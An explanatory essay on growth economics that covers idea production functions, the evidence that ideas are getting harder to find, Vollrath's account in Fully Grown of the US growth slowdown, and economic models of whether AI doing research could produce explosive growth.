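# Dietrich Vollrath on ideas, researchers and whether AI could speed up economic growth

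## How researchers produce growth, and why ideas get harder to find

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, studies long-run economic growth. He wrote the textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* with Charles Jones of Stanford University. In 2021 he applied the same theory to artificial intelligence in a review of a report by Tom Davidson, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, on whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year.

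Growth theorists try to explain why income per person in the richest countries has risen by about 2% a year for over a century. Adding machines per worker cannot explain this alone, because each extra machine adds less output than the one before. The remaining explanation is rising productivity, written A, which is output per unit of combined inputs. Since about 1990, many growth economists have attributed rising productivity to people who look for ideas. On that view, forecasting growth largely means forecasting how many people will look for ideas and how much each of them will find.

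### Why ideas differ from other inputs

In this literature, an idea is a piece of knowledge that raises output from given inputs and that any number of people can use at once. Economists call such a good nonrival. In a blog post that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* excerpted, Vollrath illustrates this by comparing blueprints with nails. A thousand builders can work from the same blueprint, while a nail goes into only one board.

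An economy with twice as many people therefore needs twice as many nails to live equally well, but it can use the same blueprints. Jones and Vollrath give the example of the personal computer. Once Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had worked out the plans, doubling production took twice the circuits and a larger garage, but the computer didn't have to be invented again. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it.

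With those increasing returns, if capital and labour each earn exactly what their last unit adds to output, their combined income uses up everything the economy makes, leaving nothing to pay inventors. The economist Paul Romer solved this problem in a 1990 model by giving inventors patents. Firms that hold a patent charge more than their costs, capital earns less than its last unit adds, and the difference pays for research.

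### The idea production function

Just as more car workers make more cars, more researchers should find more ideas. The general form of the rule, which Jones and Vollrath build up step by step, is

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

The left side is the number of new ideas per year. S is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets how fast they make discoveries.

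The exponent λ, between zero and one, allows for duplication. When two teams pursue the same discovery, the economy gets one idea instead of two, so doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas. Jones and Vollrath call this "stepping on toes". At λ = 1 there is no duplication.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect present research, and most of the argument in this field is about its value. Calculus and the laser made later researchers more productive, which raises φ. But people may also find the obvious ideas first, like anglers fishing out a pond, which would lower φ.

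| Value of φ | Effect of past ideas on a researcher's output of new ones | Growth rate of A if the number of researchers never changes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Each new idea is harder to find | Fades towards zero |
| 0 | The two effects cancel | Fades towards zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Past ideas help, less than proportionally | Fades towards zero, more slowly |
| Exactly 1 | Past ideas help in exact proportion | Constant |
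| Above 1 | Past ideas help more than proportionally | Accelerates |

In the φ = 0 row, researchers never become less productive, but growth still slows because the same number of new ideas is a smaller share of a larger stock. If researchers find 100 ideas every year, the stock grows by 10% when it contains 1,000 ideas, but by only 1% when it contains 10,000.

Dividing both sides of the rule by A gives the growth rate of productivity:

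g = θ S^λ / A^(1−φ)

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g. Setting them equal gives the long-run growth rate:

g = λn / (1−φ)

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that long-run productivity growth depends on how fast research effort grows. Since researchers cannot outnumber people, this ultimately depends on how fast the population grows. In this theory, a research subsidy does not affect the long-run growth rate.

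The link to population is hard to test. Ideas cross borders, so the model treats the advanced world as one unit, and comparing fast-growing with slow-growing countries can't test it. Jones and Vollrath point instead to two thousand years of history, in which population growth and income growth both accelerated around the Industrial Revolution. This evidence is suggestive at best, since richer societies could also feed more people.

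### Strong and weak scale effects

Romer's original model is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1. The stock of ideas then drops out of the growth equation, leaving g = θS, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. This result, called the strong scale effect, made the model attractive to people interested in policy, because a lasting subsidy for research would permanently raise growth.

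It also made the model easy to check. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that research effort had risen enormously in the industrial countries with no matching rise in growth. US growth has stayed close to 1.8% a year for a century. He fixed the model by letting φ fall below 1, which produces the semi-endogenous formula above. The same evidence counts against any φ greater than 1, since growth would then speed up even with a fixed population.

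The revised model still has a scale effect, but a weaker one. Suppose a government permanently doubles the share of people who do research. With λ = 1 and φ = 0, productivity growth doubles at once, say from 2% to 4%. The stock of ideas then grows faster than the number of researchers, so productivity growth gradually falls back to 2%. Productivity ends up permanently twice as high as it would otherwise have been, but it grows no faster than before.

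### Eighteen times the researchers for the same Moore's Law

Jones's objection rested on economy-wide totals. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for the same pattern within particular industries. They define research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing spending on research and development, including salaries and laboratories, by the average wage of college graduates. The result is the number of people the budget could have hired. This method also gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

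Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is steady growth of 35% a year. To measure the research effort behind it, they added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. This effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since they treat the growth of chip density as constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year, which halves it about every ten years. Narrower and broader definitions of semiconductor research give falls of anywhere from 8-fold to 26-fold. The version that Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 also uses the 18-fold figure.

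They found similar declines elsewhere. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year in work to raise crop yields, at a similar rate in work to improve survival from cancer and heart disease, and by around 10% a year in a sample of listed companies. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

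These numbers allow a rough estimate of φ. Research effort in the aggregate data grew by 4.3% a year. If income per person grew by 1.8% a year and λ is 1, then 1−φ is about 2.4, and φ is about −1.4. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise the level of productivity by a third in the long run, and a research workforce growing at 1% a year would sustain growth of only 0.4% a year. The estimate is crude because it compares American research with American growth, though Americans also use ideas from other countries. But it shows how much of past growth depended on the research workforce expanding much faster than the population, and that expansion cannot continue forever. Jones concludes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly for this reason, and could slow markedly.

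Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title for their study would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. An essay in an OECD volume illustrates the difference with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. The annual gain in bushels did not decline, but the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. In terms of the production function, this looks like φ = 0. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls whenever φ is below 1, so ideas can get "harder to find" in their sense even if earlier discoveries do not make later ones more difficult.

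### New products as an escape

Growth might also stay steady as research grows because a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products. If the number of researchers per product stays the same, each product can improve at a constant rate even as the total number of researchers grows. Young proposed a model like this in *Growth without Scale Effects* in 1998, and several other economists did so around the same time. In these models, policy can again affect long-run growth, and growth can continue without a growing population.

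Bloom and colleagues designed their case studies largely to answer the argument that research productivity is constant within each product. They found that it is not constant in chips or corn. But Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, present a version of the argument that is consistent with those findings. In their model, a new firm introduces a technology, improves it until no improvements are left, and then exits. A newcomer arrives with a different technology that still has room to improve. Ideas get harder to find within every line of technology, but the economy as a whole keeps growing at the same pace. Case studies that follow one line for decades could not detect this.

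So the case studies show diminishing returns within a line of research but don't settle the value of φ for the whole economy. The aggregate figures are some evidence against the rival account, though, because research effort has grown faster than population. If the number of product lines has only kept up with population, researchers per line have still multiplied, and growth should have risen at least somewhat. The number of lines would have had to grow about as fast as research itself for variety to absorb the whole 23-fold increase.

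Trammell raises a stranger difficulty in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. If spreading researchers across more products holds growth down, then concentrating them on fewer products should speed it up. In almost all of these models it does so without limit, and shrinking the range of products fast enough makes output infinite in an arbitrarily short time. Any country, or even a large firm, could have tried some version of this, and it seems unlikely that everyone overlooked it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety back to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly 100-fold rise in the level of consumption. A modeller can avoid this result by assuming that extra researchers on any one product achieve very little, but that assumption nearly rules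 out scale effects from the start.

It is less clear how much this weakens the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which firms do run out of improvements. Trammell guesses that the growing difficulty of research explains most, but not all, of the long fall in progress per researcher.

### Patents that keep coming

Another challenge is that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from productivity growth rather than observing them directly. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, splits this inference into two links, from research spending to patents and from patents to growth. Its May 2026 version, by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, follows the patenting of US firms from 1977 to 2021, including the many that are not listed on a stock exchange.

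They find that the first link, between research spending and patents, has not weakened. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, and so did counts that give more weight to influential patents. Among listed companies alone, unweighted patents per dollar fell, which may be why earlier researchers saw a decline. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it got 4.8% more. The second link, between patents and growth, did not weaken either. Firms whose patent stock grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth that firms achieved for reasons unrelated to their own patents fell, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suspect that firms now learn less from one another's ideas.

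Part of the disagreement is again about units. Patents per dollar measures the flow of new ideas per unit of effort, while Bloom and colleagues divide that flow by the existing stock of ideas. If φ = 0, the first measure would stay constant while the second would keep falling. But units don't explain the whole disagreement, because Fort and colleagues also report that the aggregate patent stock grew at a rising percentage rate over the period. If every patent raised productivity by a fixed percentage, economic growth should have sped up.

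The weak point is whether a patent is worth that. Many ideas are never patented, and Fort and colleagues grant that these could matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Their data also show the pattern that started the dispute, in which research spending has tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. A given amount of research therefore still produces less growth than it did. Their results bear on the reason. If knowledge has stopped spreading between firms, the remedy may lie in competition or patent law, and a larger research workforce would address the wrong problem. Vollrath should be fairly receptive to this argument, since he too warns that measured productivity is a poor stand-in for technology, as Clancy recounts in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*.

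### Vollrath on knife-edge conditions

Davidson's report makes a different criticism of growth theory, which is that most models that yield steady exponential growth do so only under a knife-edge condition, an assumption that has to hold exactly. Romer's model requires φ to be 1. At 0.99 growth eventually fades if the number of researchers is fixed, and at 1.01 it explodes. Davidson took this as a theoretical reason to doubt that growth will stay exponential for the rest of the century. He extended the point to semi-endogenous models, which produce a constant growth rate only if the population grows exponentially.

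Vollrath replied that the criticism is fair to the early models, and that he doubts anyone still builds on them. Semi-endogenous models, he wrote, need no particular parameter value. Any φ below 1 will do. Nor did he accept that population growth is a knife-edge of the same sort, since φ is something nobody can observe and the number of people is something anyone can count. Whether that number grows exponentially is, to him, immaterial to how the model works. If population growth slows, productivity growth should slow with it, and he thought the record so far consistent with that. (He added that AI might change the relationship.)

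This defends the theory well but gives weaker support for steady growth. Davidson had asked whether economists have grounds to expect constant exponential growth, and Vollrath's answer amounts to saying that semi-endogenous models do not guarantee it. If the population levels off, they predict a long slowdown.

Vollrath writes in his reply that in these models "growth in productivity is proportional to the number of people", and then narrows this to people doing research. This is correct at a single moment, at least when λ is 1, because with the stock of ideas fixed, twice the researchers means twice the growth. As a claim about the long run, it would be Romer's strong scale effect, which Jones's 1995 evidence counted against. In the formal result, long-run growth is proportional to the growth rate of the research workforce. If the number of researchers stayed at ten million, growth would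 continue steadily forever on the literal reading of Vollrath's sentence, but would fade towards zero in the semi-endogenous model. Vollrath clearly means the semi-endogenous result, because he next argues that a falling rate of population growth should reduce productivity growth.

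## What Fully Grown says about the slowdown

In *Fully Grown*, Vollrath (2019) asks why US output per person grew by 2.25% a year between 1950 and 2000 but by only about 1% a year after that. He concludes that the slowdown was mostly not caused by ideas becoming harder to find, which semi-endogenous theory would suggest as an obvious cause. The 2008 financial crisis cannot be the whole explanation either, because the slowdown began before it and other rich countries slowed at around the same time.

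Vollrath starts with growth accounting. This splits growth in output per person into the parts that come from physical capital (buildings, equipment and software), from human capital (the number of workers and their hours, schooling and experience) and from productivity, which is whatever remains. Slides for a talk on the book, Vollrath's *Fully Grown* (2021), contain these figures, in percentage points a year:

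| Contribution to growth in output per person | 1950–2000 | 2000–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | −0.22 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Human capital | 0.96 | −0.15 | −1.11 |
| – schooling | 0.70 | 0.31 | −0.39 |
| – experience | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| – workers as a share of the population | 0.45 | −0.35 | −0.80 |
| – hours per week | −0.25 | −0.19 | +0.06 |
| Productivity | 1.51 | 1.26 | −0.25 |
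| Total | 2.25 | 1.00 | −1.25 |

He then attributes 0.80 of the missing 1.25 points to smaller families and ageing, and 0.20 to the shift of spending from goods to services. Another 0.15 is lost because workers change jobs and firms open and close less often than they used to, and 0.10 because Americans move around the country less. He attributes none of the slowdown to taxes, regulation, trade or inequality.

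The list of causes doesn't quite match the table. Human capital falls by 1.11 points in the table but 0.80 in the list, and Vollrath doesn't explain the gap in the slides. The 0.80 equals the change in workers as a share of the population, so he may have left the slower gains in schooling out of the list. The other three causes, which work through productivity, add up to 0.45, but productivity growth in the table fell by only 0.25. (If the later period stops in 2008, it fell by 0.41, which is much closer.) Human capital is by far the largest cause in both the list and the table.

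### A one-time wave of workers

American women had more than three and a half children each in the late 1950s and around two by 1980, according to *The upside of slow growth*, a strategy+business review of the book. A fall in births at first helps output per person, because there are fewer children to support and, if a large generation is starting work at the same time, workers make up a growing share of the population. The baby boomers had also spent longer in school than their parents. Decades later, the fall in births has the opposite effect, because the large generation retires and a smaller one replaces it. Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, dates this change to the early 2000s, when the number of old people per worker started to rise.

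Schooling was also a one-time gain. Jones estimates that average attainment rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, with each extra year making a worker about 5% to 7% more productive. People can't spend an ever larger part of their lives in school, and the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have levelled off since the 1990s. Clancy lists shorter working hours as another cause of the slowdown, but in Vollrath's own figures hours fell a little more slowly after 2000 than before.

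The Harvard economist Edward Glaeser tested the argument with a simpler calculation in a review for the Wall Street Journal, republished by the Manhattan Institute as *‘Fully Grown’ Review*. He looked at output per worker, which removes the effect of changes in how many people have jobs. It grew by 1.38% a year from 1970 to 2000 and by 1.29% from 2000 to 2019, so on this measure the slowdown almost disappears. His comparison leaves out the 1950s and 1960s, when the economy grew fastest.

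### Why buying more services slows the average

Productivity growth for the whole economy is roughly an average of growth in each industry, weighted by expenditure share (the industry's fraction of total spending). Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services. If goods make up 60% of spending, the average is 2.2%. If their share drops to 40%, the average falls to 1.8%, even though neither sector has slowed down.

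Vollrath takes his explanation for the productivity gap between goods and services from the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In many services, the labour itself is what people buy. A laptop is the same if half as many workers build it, but diners notice when a restaurant has half as many waiters. So goods get cheaper relative to services. People respond by buying somewhat more goods, but they spend most of the savings on health care, education and travel. Spending therefore shifts towards services, where productivity grows more slowly, because productivity in goods has grown so much. In his 2020 article, Vollrath estimates that this shift has reduced annual growth by 0.20 to 0.25 percentage points since the middle of the last century.

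Glaeser accepts the estimate but not all of the explanation. He argues that barbers and string quartets may need a fixed amount of labour but few other services do, and that productivity could grow robustly in health care and hospitality. He suspects that regulation is holding it back. Medicaid, for instance, rewards new treatments more than cheaper ones. But Vollrath had already found that more heavily regulated industries and states did not grow more slowly. That is decent evidence against regulation as a general explanation, though comparing states can't reveal the effect of a rule that applies in all of them.

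### How much is left for a failure of innovation

Human capital explains about two-thirds of the slowdown, so Clancy reasons that weaker technological progress can explain at most part of the remaining third. Vollrath finds other causes for most of that third. He also doesn't treat productivity as a measure of technology, because a fancier camera may add nothing to what the same workers and machines produce.

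In one chapter of *Fully Grown*, Vollrath concludes that the mismatch between rising research effort and flat productivity growth does not explain the slowdown. The mismatch already existed in the decades when growth was fast, which supports his conclusion.

Other economists give productivity a larger role than Vollrath does. In *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023) identify slower productivity growth as the proximate cause of the slowdown that began in the mid-2000s in the United States and the large European countries. They disagree with Vollrath partly because they study output per hour of work. Vollrath's largest cause is a fall in the share of people who work, which doesn't directly affect output per hour.

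More recent figures from Jones are harder for Vollrath to explain. Productivity growth in US private business fell from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% in 2003–2022, and in manufacturing it fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. A shift of spending towards services cannot explain the slowdown within manufacturing. Vollrath's choice of dates partly hides this, because his later period starts in 2000, and the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) places the early 2000s within the high-productivity years of the computer boom. *Fully Grown* explains well why growth since 2000 has been lower than the postwar average, but it is less convincing as a defence of innovation after about 2003.

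### A gloomy forecast and a cheerful judgement

Vollrath is pessimistic, at least about the growth rate. According to strategy+business, he expects the demographic drag to last several more decades and doubts that self-driving cars or 3D printing will change growth the way the car and the telephone did. One reason for his doubt is that many new technologies would make goods even cheaper, which would push more spending into services.

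Vollrath judges the slowdown much more favourably. He asks readers what they would give up to get back to 4% growth. Destroying half of all cars, houses and laptops would raise growth, because people would rush to replace them. Rolling back contraception and women's careers to start another baby boom would also raise it, after twenty years. Hardly anyone would agree to either, and he concludes that slow growth came from changes people wanted. He would still welcome faster growth, and recommends more immigration. By his calculation, admitting another 255,000 working-age immigrants a year, an increase of about a third on the level at the time, would let the working-age population grow as fast as the total population.

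Vollrath is less sure that the smaller causes are successes, and his slides list them under "Failures(?)". High housing costs, partly due to zoning, may keep people out of the most productive cities. In *The slowdown we wanted*, Clancy deliberately gives the most favorable reading of these causes. Slower population growth may explain why fewer firms open, and people may move less because they have put down roots. In 1960, 20% of US-born residents of Los Angeles were born in California, and by 2010 71% were. On Clancy's reading, people's own choices about work, family and where to live account for 1.05 of the 1.25 points, before counting the shift to services.

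This seems too generous. Edwards (2020) points out in *Is this the secret of successful slowing?* that the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020, which retirement after 65 can't explain. If the share had held steady, the workforce would have been 5% larger. That would have added about a quarter of a point to annual growth over the twenty years, as much as Vollrath attributes to services. Edwards blames only some of the decline on failures, such as not preparing former factory workers for other jobs, so those failures reduced annual growth by at most a quarter of a point.

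The US economy has since done somewhat better than the forecast suggests. Total output grew by about 2.5% a year in the three years before May 2026, although employment barely grew. The San Francisco Fed used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the country had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025. The estimate was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on output per unit of all inputs. The two probably differ because heavy investment in AI and data centres gave workers more equipment but had not yet made the economy much more efficient overall. The model's results for the mid-1990s are similarly mixed when it uses data only up to 1997, and a boom followed.

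### Jones's accounting of the same decades

Vollrath explains why growth fell, while Jones asks where growth of about 2% a year since 1950 came from. Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points to rising education and 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, mainly because women took jobs. Another 0.3 comes from better use of talent as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. The remaining 1.0 comes from new ideas, of which he attributes 0.7 to a rising share of people doing research and 0.3 to population growth.

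Jones calls the last split a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He assumes that a 1% increase in researchers eventually raises productivity by a third of a percent. With the labour force growing at 1% a year, population growth accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of annual growth, and he credits the rest to research intensity, the share of people who do research. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. More than 80% of growth came from changes that must eventually stop, since no share can rise above 100%.

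The two accounts agree that gains in schooling and women's entry into paid work lifted growth for decades and could not continue. They differ on how population affects growth. Vollrath argues that fewer births eventually mean fewer workers for each person the economy supports, while Jones adds that they also mean fewer future researchers, and so fewer ideas for everyone. However, a study in the NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* links a birth rate one percentage point lower to productivity growth about half a percentage point a year faster over thirty years, and to more patents for labour-saving technology. This is evidence against the view that low fertility holds back productivity within a country, but it is a weaker test of Jones's theory because ideas cross borders.

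The other large difference is research, which supplies much of the postwar growth in Jones's account but hardly appears in Vollrath's explanation of the slowdown. Both can be right, because a steady source of growth contributes nothing to a decline. But if the share of people doing research stops rising, Jones's theory predicts a slowdown on top of the one in *Fully Grown*. How quickly growth would fall depends on φ, the effect of past ideas on new discoveries. Jones calculates that productivity growth of 2% would take 14 years to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1% if φ is −2, which roughly fits the aggregate data, and about two centuries if φ is 0.8, his estimate for computer chips.

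### Europe and Australia

In June 2023 Vollrath extended the argument to Europe in a series of posts on his *Economic Growth Blog*, citing the same two kinds of cause. The post on human capital is subtitled "Demographics have entered the group chat", and in the one on productivity he blames "unintended consequences of things going right". Fernald and colleagues, by contrast, trace the slowdown in output per hour in Europe's large economies to productivity.

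The explanation does not fit every rich country. Edwards finds that in Australia the share of people in work had reached a record high by 2020, and the quality of the workforce was still improving. Growth there slowed because of weaker investment and productivity, and the expansion of services doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown.

### Which causes AI researchers could offset

AI systems that find new ideas wouldn't make the population younger, but they could make up for ageing by raising productivity. To cancel the 0.80 percentage points that Vollrath attributes to smaller families and ageing, productivity growth would have to rise from 1.26% a year to a little over 2%, well above its postwar average. Research might also reduce the drag more directly through progress against ageing, as Nintil's *Comments on 'Fully Grown'* suggests, though longer lives would at first mean more retirees.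 The further slowdown that Jones predicts is the easiest for AI systems to prevent, because they would add to research effort even if the number of human researchers stopped growing.

The effect of new ideas on services depends on what those ideas improve. Better ways to make goods would speed up the shift in spending toward services that Vollrath describes. Better ways to teach or treat patients would help, and Nintil thinks education and health care are not automated enough. Clancy expects AI to take over many jobs that now require human attention, which would weaken the premise of Baumol's argument. The argument would still hold wherever customers insist on a person, as they may with a personal trainer. Americans are also moving less, and while new ideas could make housing cheaper to build, they would not remove zoning rules.

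## What changes if AI does the research

Semi-endogenous theory predicts that growth will slow if the research workforce stops expanding. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked what would happen if AI systems joined that workforce. One of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had estimated an 80% chance that by 2100 AI would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Davidson concluded that economics didn't rule this out. He defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of the world economy. At that rate, the economy doubles in under three years. He judged explosive growth by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain.

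### A feedback loop that broke around 1880

Davidson argues that for most of history, more ideas meant more output, which fed more people, who found more ideas. Growth in gross world product took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then only a few hundred to reach 3%. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output no longer produced extra researchers, and growth stopped accelerating.

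AI could restore the loop if AI systems can replace people very effectively in both production and research, because extra output would then fund more AI systems, which would find more ideas. By default, Davidson expects that growth would then accelerate again. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly. Economists expected neither outcome. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100, although the survey gave them no information about advanced AI.

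Vollrath objected that the draft seemed to take explosive growth as the default, because growth has sped up from century to century, and then discuss reasons to doubt it. He wrote that his daughter tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed about 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed barely over 100. Biologists know a good deal about why children stop growing, and their theory predicts weight far better than extrapolation does. Vollrath would start from growth of 1% to 4% a year and ask anyone who expects 30% to show how it could happen.

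Davidson replied that he had meant to compare two possible defaults, the steady growth of the past 150 years and the accelerating growth of the past 10,000, and he edited the abstract. The objection is strong against fitted curves, such as one by Davidson's colleague David Roodman that reaches infinite output in 2047. It is much weaker against the feedback loop, which is the kind of mechanism Vollrath was asking for. Vollrath also granted that past steady growth can't rule out a change, since a forecaster in 1750 would have expected no growth at all.

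### The argument Vollrath found strongest

Vollrath thought the best argument for explosive growth was that AI could do research. In the standard models, the number of researchers limits how fast ideas arrive, and the population limits the number of researchers. That limit doesn't apply to AI systems, because companies can build more of them and make each one more capable.

Ideas can keep getting harder to find even when AI does the research. Vollrath points to work by Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University on how long researchers now take to master existing knowledge. Growth then requires more and more research effort, which a fast-growing stock of AI could supply.

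Vollrath roughly estimates that if the stock of AI grows by 20% a year while the number of human researchers can grow by only 2%, putting AI into the idea production function should make productivity grow about ten times as fast. In the long run, productivity grows at the rate g = λn/(1−φ), where n is the growth rate of research effort, λ reflects duplication and φ reflects the effect of past ideas. If λ and φ stay the same, g is proportional to n, so raising n from 2% to 20% multiplies g by ten.

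Suppose λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3. If research effort grows by 2% a year, productivity grows by 0.67% a year, and if effort grows by 20%, productivity grows by 6.7%. Even this is far from explosive. Productivity growth of 30% a year would require effort to grow by 90% a year.

With these values, long-run productivity is proportional to the cube root of effort, so doubling effort once eventually raises productivity by about 26% but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Vollrath's tenfold gain therefore needs an AI workforce that keeps growing by 20% a year.

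Productivity growth would also reach 6.7% only in the long run. If research effort had grown by 2% a year for a long time and its growth rate then jumped to 20%, it would take about 11 years for productivity growth to reach 3.3% and about 22 for it to reach 6%. Such a sudden jump is also unlikely. If AI systems began with 1% of all research effort and simply added to what people do, it would take more than 25 years for them to account for half of it.

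On the other hand, 20% a year looks low in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year, or somewhat longer excluding growth that comes from spending more on hardware. The semiconductor industry took more than four decades to achieve the same increase. If the whole economy's research effort grew tenfold every year, productivity would more than double annually under the formula. That is hard to believe, mainly because computing power may be a poor substitute for some of what research requires.

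### Research tasks that AI cannot do

If people still have to do some research tasks, and progress on other tasks can't make up for them, the number of people remains a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses it as

R = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and R is the most research effort the economy could get with unlimited computing power. The parameter σ, which is below 1 here, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If σ is 0.5, automating half of all tasks can at most quadruple research effort, and automating 90% can multiply it by at most 100.

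With 1−φ = 3, a hundredfold rise in effort would eventually make productivity about 4.6 times as high. This gain would be enormous but would happen only once. Growth would then fall back to the rate that the number of human researchers can sustain, unless AI took over still more tasks.

More capable AI raises this ceiling, but reaching it also takes a large supply of AI labour. With fixed hardware, that supply grows only when efficiency improvements let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the model, these improvements play the same role as population growth in the human version of the theory. A fixed population of AI researchers, even a brilliant one, could not keep productivity growing exponentially, for the same reason that a fixed human population could not.

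History gives the sceptics some support. A post on the blog Conversable Economist (2026) points out that many inventions of the past 150 years, such as better scientific instruments, automated part of research, and that none of them seems to have changed the long-run US growth rate. But growth might have slowed without them. They also couldn't carry out a whole research project, so they are weak evidence about the effects of machines that can.

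AI could speed up growth even if research always needs people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026) model research in which AI condenses existing knowledge and people supply the final creative step. Although the population is constant, long-run growth is proportional to how fast AI improves, because people can use a growing stock of knowledge only if AI keeps it digestible. The model also has an "AI trap", in which, over some range, faster AI progress filters out knowledge that would have been useful, so each researcher becomes less productive and a larger share of people has to do research to sustain the faster growth.

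### Experiments, and the spread of ideas

Researchers also need ways to test their ideas, which in AI research mostly means computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI made research labour grow by 20% a year while a laboratory added no computing power, the combined input would grow by only 11%. Even 11% may be too high, because in this formula extra labour can replace missing experiments without limit.

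*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how tightly computing power limits AI research. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the few available data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion in AI capabilities.

Most other fields would probably benefit less. An AI agent can quickly test a change to code, but a crop scientist has to wait for the harvest. Adding more AI researchers may not shorten such delays much, and Epoch AI argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay a technological explosion. Many copies of one model might also pursue the same ideas, which would push λ below the values that economists assume for human researchers.

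Ideas then have to spread. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank EIG, starts from Fort and colleagues' finding that US firms still get plenty of patents from their research, and looks at other possible causes of slow growth. It suggests that ideas now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, that slower labour force growth has reduced the number of start-ups, and that large firms use political connections to protect themselves. AI that does research would do little directly about any of these problems.

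This is a good reason to expect less from each new idea, but it doesn't by itself refute Vollrath's argument. If firms always put half of all useful ideas into practice, productivity will be lower than it could be, but it will still grow faster when research effort grows faster. The fraction would have to keep falling to cancel that gain.

### When output buys more AI

The analysis so far assumes that the stock of AI grows at a fixed rate. In Davidson's loop, that growth speeds up because a richer economy can afford more AI systems. Whether productivity growth then accelerates depends on how much each gain in productivity increases research effort.

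With λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3, the economy needs eight times the research effort to keep growing at the same rate after productivity doubles. If people still do the production work and the stock of machinery doesn't change, doubling productivity only doubles output, which pays for about twice as many AI researchers. Growth therefore slows to a quarter of its previous rate, even though research is automated and funded out of output.

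If machines can do the production work too, the growth rate itself keeps rising, even if ideas get much harder to find. Twice as many machines produce twice as much output, which can be invested in more machines, and each new idea makes all of them more productive. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models in which AI can do essentially all work, similarly conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. They find that automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

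Vollrath made a related suggestion at the end of his review, pointing Davidson to older work by the economists Robert Solow and Olivier de La Grandville. An extra machine normally adds less output than the one before, because there are only so many workers to operate it. But if capital can replace labour easily enough, the return on an extra machine never falls below a certain floor. Output per person can then keep rising through investment alone, provided people save enough to outpace wear and tear and population growth. Vollrath thought AI, perhaps in the form of robots, might make this possible. He wrote that this might have the same result as productivity growth, though it would not strictly count as such.

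This route depends on machines that can do physical work. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Charles Jones said that good robots might take another decade or so to develop, with AI helping to design them. He added that if robots and AI together could do everything people do, the models economists use to explain past growth would predict explosive growth.

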